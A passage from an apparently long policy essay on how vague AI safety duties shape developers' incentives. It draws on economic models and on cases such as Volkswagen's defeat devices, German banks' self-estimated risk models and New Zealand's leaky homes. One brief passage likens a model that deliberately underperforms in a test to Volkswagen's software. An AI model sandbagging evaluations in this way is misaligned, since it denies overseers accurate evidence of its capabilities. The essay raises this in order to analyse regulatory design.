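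In Puller's numerical example, the lack of commitment leads a monopolist to stop innovating altogether, and regulation achieves 83 per cent of the possible welfare gain instead of 98 per cent. With two competing firms, innovation falls only from 0.10 to 0.08 on the model's scale, and regulation still achieves 99 per cent of the possible gain. Neither firm can safely hold back, because the other might innovate and push the standard up.

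This protection weakens when rivals can copy the innovation. If 40 per cent of each firm's technology leaks to the other, innovation halves, from 0.08 to 0.04, and if 80 per cent leaks, it stops. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) observes that an AI company that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can't stop competitors from using it. A developer would have to convince the regulator that its method works without revealing the method to rivals.

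The oil company Unocal managed this with patents. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's pending patent. According to Puller, Unocal didn't announce the patent or its plan to collect royalties until 1995. Courts later allowed it to charge other refiners 5.75 cents a gallon for infringing the patent. The standards raised its rivals' costs, but the regulator hadn't known they would also earn Unocal money.

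The regulator in Puller's model also worries about competition. If one firm finds compliance slightly harder than the other, the regulator holds the standard down to keep both in business, which weakens the leader's reason to innovate. If the gap is larger, the leader may innovate much more to push the standard up and drive its rival out, which gives the public cleaner technology but one fewer competitor. For some of these larger gaps, a regulator that can't commit gets more innovation than one that can.

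These results depend on strong assumptions. Puller assumes that the regulator wants to maximise welfare, applies one standard to everyone, and knows exactly what each firm has invented and what compliance costs, and that research spending produces predictable results. Puller says that the outcomes are sensitive to the chosen equations and numbers, and doesn't claim that they hold generally. The assumption that the regulator can see and understand each method is particularly doubtful in AI. If the regulator can't, a developer that wanted a higher standard might have trouble getting the regulator to raise it.

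A regulator can also use uncertainty about future rules to encourage innovation. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government may sometimes do best by threatening tighter regulation and following through only some of the time, since firms innovate when they might face the stricter rule.

### When nobody knows the required level

Under an open-ended duty, Alder has to choose its safeguards before it knows what a regulator or court will accept. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out what this means for profit-maximising firms, treating the required level as a random quantity that the firm learns only after it has acted. They returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the article that later work on legal uncertainty usually cites.

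In the example, Alder pays a penalty of 100 if it turns out to have removed too little harm. Lawyers tell it that the required level is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. Within that range, each extra million dollars of harm that Alder removes cuts the chance of a penalty by 1/40, which lowers the expected penalty by 2.5. Even at 120, removing another million costs only 1.2 with the old method. Alder therefore removes 120, which eliminates the risk of a penalty. This costs 72, less than the certain penalty of 100 if it does nothing.

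If the required level could be anywhere from 0 to 200, each extra million removed cuts the chance of a penalty by only 1/200, which is worth 0.5. With the old method, the cost of removing the next million reaches 0.5 once Alder has removed 50, so Alder stops there and accepts a 75 per cent chance of a penalty. With the new method, it stops at 100 and accepts a 50 per cent chance.

The calculation follows from what economists call a first-order condition, which identifies the point where a small change in either direction no longer helps. Here it is:

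cost of removing the next unit of harm = penalty × fall in the chance of paying it

For the old method and the wide range, this gives 0.01*a* = 100 × 1/200, so *a* = 50. For the new method, 0.005*a* = 100 × 1/200, so *a* = 100. Calfee and Craswell derive an equivalent condition for a fixed fine, but they measure the harm a firm causes instead of the harm it removes.

Both ranges have the same midpoint, 100, which is also the level that best balances costs and harm with the old method. But Alder removes 20 more than that under the narrow range and 50 less under the wide one. Vagueness can therefore produce either over-compliance or under-compliance, even when the regulator is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Calfee and Craswell prove this more generally and reject the common assumption that errors in the two directions cancel out.

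### Does a vague duty reward the better method?

Under the wide range, Alder removes twice as much harm if it has the new method. With a fixed floor of 100, having the method would not have changed the amount. The vague duty therefore leads a developer that already has a better method to provide more safety.

But it gives Alder less reason to acquire the new method. With the old method, Alder expects to pay 12.5 for safeguards and 75 in penalties, or 87.5 in total. With the new method, it expects to pay 75. The saving of 12.5 is half of what it would be under the fixed floor, and far less than the switching cost of 40. The narrow range produces a larger saving of 36, but that is still too little, and Alder would remove 120 with either method.

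A larger penalty can solve the problem. According to Calfee and Craswell, the right fine equals the harm caused by one more unit of carelessness, divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. In the wide range, that is 1 divided by 1/200, or 200. At that penalty, Alder removes 100 of harm with the old method and 200 with the new one. The new method saves Alder 50, so it switches, as it did when it paid for all remaining harm.

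The formula accounts only for small changes in behaviour, so it can be misleading when the range is narrow. If the required level is between 80 and 120, the formula gives a penalty of 40. Removing 100 of harm would then cost Alder 70, including expected penalties. Doing nothing and paying the fine would cost 40, so Alder would choose to pay the fine.

The type of penalty also matters. Calfee and Craswell consider a rule under which a firm that falls short pays for all the harm it causes, including the harm that would have occurred if it had complied. The firm has less reason to be careful because it might escape payment, but it also has a reason to take extra care because doing so improves its chance of avoiding a large bill. Under the wide range, Alder removes 125 with the old method and 167 with the new one, and the new method saves it 52.

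If a firm that falls short pays only for the harm above the permitted level, the second force disappears. A developer just short of the standard owes almost nothing, so it has little reason to make sure it passes. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then leads only to under-compliance. Alder removes 67 with the old method and 100 with the new one, and saves just 17. Calfee and Craswell also find that when firms might have to pay for all the harm, those that dislike risk take more care than these figures suggest.

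| Rule | Harm removed, old method | Harm removed, new method | Saving from new method | Switch at a cost of 40? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Fixed floor of 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | No |
| Charge for all remaining harm | 100 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| Required level 80–120, penalty 100 | 120 | 120 | 36 | No |
| Required level 0–200, penalty 100 | 50 | 100 | 12.5 | No |
| Required level 0–200, penalty 200 | 100 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
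| Required level 0–200, pay for all remaining harm if short | 125 | 167 | 52 | Yes |
| Required level 0–200, pay for the shortfall only | 67 | 100 | 17 | No |

Alder might welcome a clear floor, even a quite demanding one. The vague duty with a range of 0 to 200 costs it 87.5 with the old method. A fixed floor of 130 would cost it 84.5 and remove 130 of harm instead of 50. Baker and Raskolnikov similarly explain in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* why large companies lobby for clearer rules and accept less favourable terms in return. More uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will reject what a firm has done, and the firm can recover only a little of that loss by adjusting its conduct.

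Uncertainty may also shrink with experience. As a regulator accepts some safety reports and rejects others, developers and their lawyers learn roughly what it will accept, and the open-ended duty becomes close to a fixed minimum. In the example, narrowing the range from 0–200 to 80–120 raises the harm Alder removes from 50 to 120, but it also eliminates the extra safety the new method would have brought.

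*Probabilistic Compliance*, a law article that offers an alternative to this style of analysis, agrees that less uncertainty tends to make firms more compliant. But it predicts that the market for legal advice will reduce compliance over time, unless the regulator either clarifies the law or stresses that it remains ambiguous.

In all these calculations, the required level stays the same when Alder adopts the new method. If the reviewer instead expects more from a developer with better tools, the ratchet effect returns. The calculations also assume that the reviewer can accurately measure how much harm Alder has removed. If a persuasive report can lower the chance of a penalty as much as real protection can, Alder will choose whichever costs less.

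### When a weak AI safety rule backfires

Often, one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, before it reaches the public. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for only one of these companies.

In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25. The final product's safety is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

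A regulator then requires the second company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the companies already reach. The first company now knows that its partner must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety and earns 0.245. The second company does all the safety work and barely breaks even. The final safety level falls to 0.49.

The first company wouldn't have tried this without the rule, because its partner would have added only 0.25 and their shared revenue would have halved. The paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect if the revenue split stays equal. A floor just above 0.375 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the second company will backfire.

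Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the first must reach 0.5 and the second must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. A simple agreement couldn't achieve this without regulation to make the second company's promise credible, because once the first had invested, the second would profit by doing less than it had promised.

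These results follow from assuming that customers pay more for a safer product, that the companies agree how to split revenue before either invests, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor perfectly. Laufer and colleagues also assume that costs rise with the square of the safety added, but they expect the result to hold for a wider set of cost curves. The backfiring case is most relevant to a law that regulates only the uses of AI. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk and the three state laws apply to model developers, so they don't create this problem.

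### When the market pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. In the paper's setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost when the model makes a mistake, for example by giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider isn't liable, but it can charge more for a safer model. Both the provider and the firms can reduce mistakes by paying for more safety training data.

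Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little, because a safer model benefits every firm that uses it, but each firm negotiates its fee separately and the provider captures only part of the benefit. The firms might all gain by jointly paying for a safer model, but they don't do so when they negotiate separately.

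In this model, a minimum safety level never reduces investment. If it is higher than what the firms would choose anyway, they invest more, and otherwise nothing changes. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simplified costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of investment probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so a provider that neglects safety has a less valuable product to sell. In the earlier model, the companies agree how to split the revenue before they invest.

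Tsoy's equations also show when a cheaper method improves safety. If extra training data prevents mistakes at one plausible rate, halving the cost of that data leads a firm to raise its target for safety training by about 41 per cent. If a legal minimum is already above that new target, the firm stays at the minimum and saves money. Alder behaves the same way under a fixed floor, although in Tsoy's equations the reward for safety comes from the market instead of a regulator's charge.

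Higher fines for mistakes also increase investment, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Very strict minimum standards could persuade firms not to use the model or drive the provider out of the market. These effects matter in Tsoy's welfare calculation, whose main version omits the harm that mistakes do to consumers. Including this harm would favour stricter rules.

The model is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. Travel agencies notice frequent mistakes and lose customers because of them. They have no comparable experience to help them estimate the chance that an AI model helps someone make a weapon, and most of the victims would not be their customers. Tsoy also assumes that all the firms are alike, that extra safety training doesn't make an AI model less useful, and that audits enforce the rules perfectly.

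Both AI models treat safety as a number that the regulator can observe, so a company cannot choose between making its product safer and making it look safer. That simplification is reasonable for studying how companies share costs, but it removes one of the main difficulties with an open-ended duty, under which the developer chooses the test as well as the safeguard.

### Rewards for going beyond the floor

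A government that wants to keep a fixed floor can pay developers to exceed it. In the example, the regulator keeps the floor at 100 but pays Alder 90 cents for each dollar of harm it removes beyond that. With the old method, Alder gains nothing, because removing harm beyond 100 costs more than a dollar per dollar removed. With the new method, it removes 180, spends 81 and receives 72. Its net cost falls from 50 to 9, and the saving of 41 just covers the cost of switching. If the regulator paid 60 cents, the saving would be only 26, and Alder would keep the old method.

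If a tax credit for adopting the new method covered 40 per cent of the switching cost, Alder's share would fall to 24, slightly less than the 25 the method saves under the floor. Alder would switch but still remove only 100 of harm. The government would have spent 16 to make compliance cheaper without making the public safer. To get more safety, it would also have to raise the floor or reward results.

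Rewarding results requires someone to measure the harm that a developer has prevented, which nobody can do reliably for rare catastrophes. A tax credit for research spending is easier to administer because officials can check invoices and payrolls, but developers receive it whether or not the research succeeds.

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes tax credits for AI safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That act used credits to draw drug companies towards rare diseases that offered little profit, and hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel argues that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed how they spent the next dollar. AI developers could respond in the same way when deciding whether to assign engineers and computing power to safety. Arbel cites OpenAI as evidence that developers put other work ahead of safety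 in these decisions. The company promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, provided only 1 to 2 per cent.

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to tell apart from ordinary work on better models. Many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable, even if the developer does nothing specific about safety. Arbel replies that companies already have such strong reasons to invest in capabilities that it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. That answers the concern about secret diversion, but a developer could also, without any elaborate scheme, interpret "safety" broadly and claim the subsidy for research it would have done anyway.

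A subsidy is also hard to set when the government doesn't know what switching costs each developer, because it may offer too little to persuade some and more than others need. In *Adoption Subsidy versus Technology Standards under Asymmetric Information*, Ossokina and Swank (2008) compare subsidies with direct technology rules when firms know more than the government about these costs. They find that the policymaker may want to commit to its policy in advance, which is also the usual remedy for the ratchet effect.

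In Tsoy's model, the best recipient of a safety subsidy depends on who is doing the additional safety work. If the firms that use the AI model are investing, subsidising them raises overall safety. If they have stopped because the provider already does enough, the subsidy has to go to the provider. The government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Patents could reward disclosure without a direct subsidy. Arbel suggests requiring inventors to license safety methods to competitors at modest, fair rates. If Alder reveals its method and the regulator raises the floor to 200, a licence would save Birch up to 100 of the 200 it would otherwise have to spend, before switching costs. A fee of more than 50 would cover Alder's extra cost from the higher floor and give it a reason to reveal the method.

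Arbel would also reward customers, for example with a 10 per cent tax credit for using AI services that pass a safety certification. Foreign developers would have the same reason to qualify as American ones, because American buyers would get the credit whichever certified developer they chose. But certification sets another minimum, and a developer's customers get no larger credit if it exceeds that minimum. Arbel proposes updating the criteria every six or twelve months. That would keep certified developers improving, but it could also lead one of them to hold back a better method so that the next test didn't require it.

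## What happened under similar duties in other industries?

Governments have long told power plants, engine makers, banks and builders what to achieve while leaving them at least some choice of method. Most of these rules set a number, such as a pollution limit, so they are more precise than a duty to keep risk acceptable. New Zealand's building code came closest to an open-ended duty because it set only broad aims. Firms under these rules changed their methods, but often used the new ones to cut costs or pass a test.

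### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make most new coal-fired power plants use scrubbers to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70 per cent. The scrubber requirement protected the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

The 1990 amendments repealed the 90 per cent rule and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell any they didn't use. A plant that removed 95 per cent now had extra permits to sell, whereas the old rule had given it no reward for exceeding 90 per cent. The old rule resembled the fixed floor that Alder faced in the economic example, and the permits resembled the charge for all remaining harm.

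Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested whether inventors responded to the change. He matched US patents on sulphur dioxide control with data on 180 scrubbers that plants had brought into use between 1973 and 1997. For each year he added up all earlier patents, giving a patent granted *s* years before this weight:

weight = e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

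A patent's effect grows as engineers learn to use it and shrinks as it becomes obsolete, peaking after four years. Popp then estimated how the stock of knowledge from these patents affected scrubbers' removal rates and running costs, allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced.

Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing pollution. After four years, a typical patent saved $4,077 a year per scrubber and raised the removal rate by 0.0003 percentage points. A typical patent from the 1990s saved $6,445 and raised the removal rate by 0.024 points. Each gain was still small, but inventors obtained about 66 such patents a year, and each year's patents together added about 1.6 points.

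The scrubbers plants bought follow the same pattern. Of the 41 installed under the 90 per cent rule, 18 removed exactly 90 per cent and only 7 removed more. Of the 26 installed from 1990 onwards by plants outside the earlier federal rules, 19 removed at least 95 per cent.

The earlier research still had value. Popp estimated that an average pre-1990 patent would save the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, four times what American firms typically spent on research per patent. But the research did not make the air cleaner, and the savings went to the utilities or the scrubber makers unless they passed them on through lower prices.

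Older patents made almost no difference to removal, even when Popp allowed for delayed installation. Plants might have had no reason to install older inventions until the rule changed, so Popp assumed that patents took 17 years to reach their full effect. Under that assumption, the effect of inventions from the late 1970s would peak in the mid-1990s.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The later group contains only 26 scrubbers, and plants could have switched to low-sulphur coal instead, so those that installed scrubbers may have been the ones with the most to gain from high removal rates. The government also gave extra permits to firms whose equipment removed at least 90 per cent of sulphur dioxide. Inventors filed fewer relevant patents after 1990, although economists had expected permits to encourage innovation. Popp suggests that low permit prices and cheap low-sulphur coal had reduced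 the need for new scrubbers. His study is therefore better evidence about the direction of research than about its amount.

According to Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022), the permit programme cut emissions more cheaply than conventional regulation, but it saved less than expected, partly because some utilities installed expensive scrubbers when cheaper measures would have worked.

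### When "best" depends on who has to argue

Large new coal plants also had to use the "best available control technology", a phrase that resembles "state of the art" in the EU's Code of Practice. Popp writes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never defined the phrase well. Under the EPA's 1978 guidelines, a plant could reject a cleaner method by showing that it would have unreasonable effects on energy use, the environment or the economy. A state with high unemployment could accept a dirtier method because the cleaner one would lead to job losses.

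In 1987 the EPA reversed the order of review, requiring applicants to start with the most stringent method available. They could reject it only by showing that it was technically or economically infeasible, and then had to consider the next most stringent, and so on. Popp doesn't measure the effect of this change separately. But the procedure lets a regulator give "best" a definite meaning without naming a technology, and neither the AI Act nor the Code sets out such a procedure for choosing evaluations.

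A strict standard can also lead to new methods. Hounshell reviewed controls on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from coal plants, and found from patents that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States began only after governments imposed strict rules. The cost of the high-efficiency equipment later fell. A minimum standard may therefore drive research into removing more of the pollutant when existing equipment can't meet it, but once ordinary equipment can, the only remaining reward for research is lower cost.

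### Engines built for the test

Limits on vehicle emissions let manufacturers design their engines as they like, provided the engines pass a government test. In the 1990s, the American test for heavy truck engines measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force and averaged the results. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes allegations that manufacturers sold engines that passed in the laboratory but polluted more after some time on the road, when their on-board computers changed the fuel mixture to improve performance.

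Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. They cite estimates that this was like adding 65 million cars a year to American roads and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998. The manufacturers disputed that they had installed illegal "defeat devices" but agreed to pay $83 million, or less than $83 for each excess ton. It was the largest settlement the agency had then obtained.

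Volkswagen later did much the same with diesel cars. Its software recognised when a car was connected to laboratory equipment and kept emissions within the limit during the test, but on the road they could be more than 40 times the limit. Regulators missed this for nearly seven years, even though they had seen the trick in the truck case. They found out after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. Coglianese and Nash report that Volkswagen faced a $14.7 billion judgment, a steep fall in its share price and the resignation of its chief executive as a result.

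Manufacturers in both scandals used considerable engineering skill. *The Law of the Test*, a longer study of the truck case, argues that flexible rules allow, and may invite, firms to innovate in ways that pass the test while defeating its purpose. Counting new techniques would have made these companies look inventive. The scandals don't show how often manufacturers cheat, because researchers chose these cases after the cheating came to light.

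An AI developer under an open-ended duty has less need for a defeat device like Volkswagen's, because it can choose an easier test. A closer parallel would be a model that deliberately underperformed in a test, which would have the same effect as Volkswagen's software even if no engineer intended it.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany adopted in 2007, a large bank could use its own statistical models to estimate each corporate borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

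An AI developer that designs its own evaluations is in a similar position to the German banks. It builds and runs the test, loses money if the result is bad, and understands its method better than the official who reviews it. The banks were, if anything, under closer supervision than AI developers. A supervisor had to approve each model, the bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

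*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used central bank records from 2008 to 2012 to examine loans by the 45 German banks that chose this approach. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. A bank's estimates could therefore set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others, even though it reported estimates for both.

| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not yet count |
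|---|---:|---:|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The default estimates were too low in every year for loans whose capital requirements depended on them. For other loans, the estimates matched actual defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Using actual default rates instead would have raised the capital required for the first group of loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

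The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced the capital the bank had to hold for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

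The banks seem to have known about the risk. They charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, and those rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from company accounts and could do so for only some of the loans. The underestimates were also largest where banks had the most to gain from them. These were loans to low-risk firms, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital, and loans by banks that were short of capital or relied heavily on lending.

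Behn and colleagues say their paper isn't about outright fraud, and banks didn't lower their existing estimates when a loan moved to the new system. The problem was worse for new loans. Compared with estimates for loans made in the year before the reform, estimates for loans made in the year after it fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and 1 point more in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a loan officer who knows something unfavourable about a borrower has less reason to enter it into the model when doing so will raise the bank's costs.

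The models that supervisors had approved were also better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. A bank could therefore truthfully tell its supervisor that its method had improved, even though the method understated the overall level of risk. Similarly, an AI developer's new tests might correctly rank its latest model as more dangerous than the previous one but wrongly place both below the threshold for extra safeguards.

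The gap between capital and losses was wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. It appeared smaller for firms that also had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating. This result is tentative because only 0.1 per cent of firms in the sample had such a rating.

The study is a limited guide to whether the policy was a mistake. It covers one country, and Behn and colleagues accept that the pattern could have other explanations. They also don't weigh the lost capital against the benefits of extra lending, which grew by about 9 per cent at banks using their own models relative to other banks. International regulators have since restricted banks' modelling choices under Basel III, but still allow banks to use their own models.

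### Plans that reduced pollution

American factories provide a more encouraging case. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. A plant had to review how it used these chemicals and write its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such regulations. Plants under the regulations reduced their toxic releases more than the others did, and were more likely to adopt "source reduction", which means changing a production process so that it creates less waste, instead of treating the waste afterwards. Requiring firms to study the problem thus led some of them to change their methods, even though the regulations didn't name a better one.

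One likely reason is that factories buy less of a chemical when they waste less of it. Once managers had to look for ways to cut waste, some probably found changes that saved at least as much money as they cost. An AI developer may find similar savings in areas such as security or record-keeping. It has less to gain from better elicitation, which costs money and may show that the developer needs further safeguards.

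Bennear relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a national database of what plants themselves report. She checked whether plants under the rules listed fewer chemicals, which would be one way to appear cleaner. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* gives another reason for care with such data. It finds that when states made it easier for regulators to monitor pollution, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A rise might mean only that plants had become more honest. The study nevertheless finds that state programmes to make pollution prevention cheaper led to significant reductions, which supports Bennear's general result.

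### A safety case that became paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but the Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record must be safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

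A safety case is supposed to make the people writing it look for reasons a system might fail. Those who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft started by assuming the aircraft was safe and collected support for that conclusion. They could do this without lying, and a reviewer who shared their assumption had little reason to object.

Supporters of safety cases often point to offshore oil and gas. Britain began requiring safety cases there after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and many in the industry credit them with making platforms safer. Their effect is hard to separate from that of better equipment, new management and the shock of the disaster itself, and a few years without an explosion can also be due to luck. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017) reports a similar warning from the National Academies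 that the effectiveness of rules meant mainly to prevent rare catastrophes is inherently hard to assess.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

In 1991, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with broad aims, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders use any method that met them. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how lightly the government checked the results. Developers could choose a local authority or a private certifier to approve their buildings, and the law didn't require inspections during construction. Neither the local authorities nor the private certifiers could reliably judge the new methods.

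Builders did innovate, adopting continuous outer cladding and untreated timber frames, which were cheaper but unsuited to a wet climate. Water got behind the cladding and the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports estimates of between 22,000 and 89,000 affected homes and a total liability of 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. Many of the companies responsible no longer existed, so local authorities and taxpayers paid much of the bill. The government adopted a more prescriptive law in 2004.

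May describes a "race to the bottom" in which property developers could look for the most lenient place to build and the most lenient certifier. Zuccollo and Hensen emphasise ignorance more than cynicism. Builders had made changes one at a time, for separate reasons, and even people who warned about one change didn't foresee their combined effect. AI developers could make the same mistake if they tested each change to a model separately, though they could at least test the finished model before release.

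The reform may still have been worthwhile. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Brent Layton's estimate that the leaks had a net cost of about 1.4 billion dollars in 1991 terms. If the freer rules had raised the building industry's productivity by 1.8 per cent a year, the gain would have covered that cost. Nobody has shown that they did, but the official inquiries recommended keeping performance-based rules and repairing the checks.

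*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the reform, explains why repairing them would be difficult. Under the old rules, building methods changed slowly, and the industry learned from small failures. The new rules allowed larger changes but created no institution to collect the knowledge needed to judge them. The study suggests treating a new method as an explicit experiment. Where that isn't possible and the risk is high, it accepts that regulators may have to return to slow trial and error.

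### Coglianese's four pitfalls

In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese, who prefers management-based rules for AI, describes four problems with such standards: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision.

Conflict is the least useful warning sign in these cases. A regulator may hear few complaints because it supervises well or because it requires too little. Truck makers fought the EPA's accusations and New Zealand homeowners sued their local councils, but only after the damage was done. German banks' estimates drifted downwards during a long, orderly approval process with their supervisors.

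The diesel scandals are best described as fraud and gaming. New Zealand's developers also gamed the system by choosing lenient certifiers, although the law allowed it. The truck engines were also a case of "teaching to the test", which means satisfying the letter of a rule at the expense of its purpose. The banks went further, because they had written the test themselves. An open-ended AI duty gives AI developers the same opportunity unless someone else can reject their test or run another one.

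Tunnel vision occurs when a standard measures one goal and firms sacrifice another. American regulators required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults also had trouble opening them, so they left the containers open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but killed some children and smaller adults. A broad duty to keep risk acceptable should reduce this problem, since a developer can't defend a dangerous product by saying that nobody measured the danger. New Zealand's building code shows that broad wording isn't sufficient. An official inquiry found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and gave too little detail about keeping water out.

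The plants obeyed the rule, their scrubbers worked, and the research was real, but it went into making compliance cheaper because the rule offered no reward for removing more than 90 per cent of the pollution. None of the four pitfalls quite describes this. May lists a limited incentive to exceed the minimum among the things scholars expect from performance-based rules. That problem may matter more than cheating to a legislature that wants open-ended duties to improve AI safety methods, since enforcement would not have fixed it.

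Coglianese acknowledges that these problems can occur under any kind of rule and that researchers know surprisingly little about how performance standards work in practice. His examples are mostly failures, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Popp's and Bennear's studies are better evidence of how often things go wrong because they include ordinary plants that never caused a scandal.

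### What carries over to AI

Popp's result probably applies most directly to AI, because it depends on what firms gain and hardly at all on the technology. If the EU's AI Office came to accept a certain quality of evaluation as sufficient, developers would have reason to make that evaluation cheaper. This would be less likely under the Code's state-of-the-art standard, which is meant to keep rising, like the EPA's 1987 procedure. But a rising standard would also bring back the ratchet effect, which Popp mentions as a possible reason to avoid inventing better scrubbers but doesn't test.

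The bank study's finding also applies to AI developers, though the effect could be larger or smaller. The German banks understated the risk of default even though default has an agreed definition and a supervisor can compare a bank's estimate with thousands of outcomes. A developer estimating whether its model could help someone build a weapon has more freedom to choose the question, the test and the threshold, and there is no comparable record of outcomes to correct its estimate. But the banks gained directly from every reduction in an estimate, while a developer whose model is already well below the threshold may gain nothing from a lower score.

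AI regulators can't find mistakes the way these industries eventually did. Suppose a bank expects 1.8 per cent of its 10,000 borrowers, or 180, to default in a year, but the true rate is 2.5 per cent, so about 250 do. If the defaults are independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so one year of data is enough to reveal the error.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its models cause a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, when the true figure is 1 per cent. It would still have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent if its estimate were right. A clean record for a decade would therefore hardly help anyone tell which figure was correct. May gives nuclear power as an example of an industry where safety outcomes are similarly hard to measure.

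Some of these studies' methods don't require waiting for a disaster. Behn and colleagues could see that two banks disagreed about the same firm's risk before the firm repaid or defaulted. A regulator could ask an independent team to test a developer's model and compare the scores. If the developer's own scores were consistently lower, and the gap was widest near a threshold that triggered expensive safeguards, the regulator would have evidence of the same bias. It could also measure common failures directly, such as how often a filter lets through a dangerous request. Neither measurement gives the probability of a catastrophe, but both are harder for the developer to influence than a report it writes alone.

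The small number of regulated AI companies also limits what researchers can learn. Bennear had 31,000 plants and could compare states that adopted a rule with states that hadn't. The EU's duties apply to far fewer companies, nearly all of which operate in the same markets under the same laws. If their behaviour changes after a law takes effect, the change could have many other causes, and researchers have no large group of unregulated frontier developers to compare them with.

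The National Academies advise regulators to choose a type of rule that suits the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it. New Zealand's regulators lacked that capacity from the start. German supervisors had models to approve, years of data and annual checks, but still accepted estimates that were too low. An AI regulator would need to judge newer methods with much less information about whether they work.

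## Can a regulator tell a strong method from a persuasive report?

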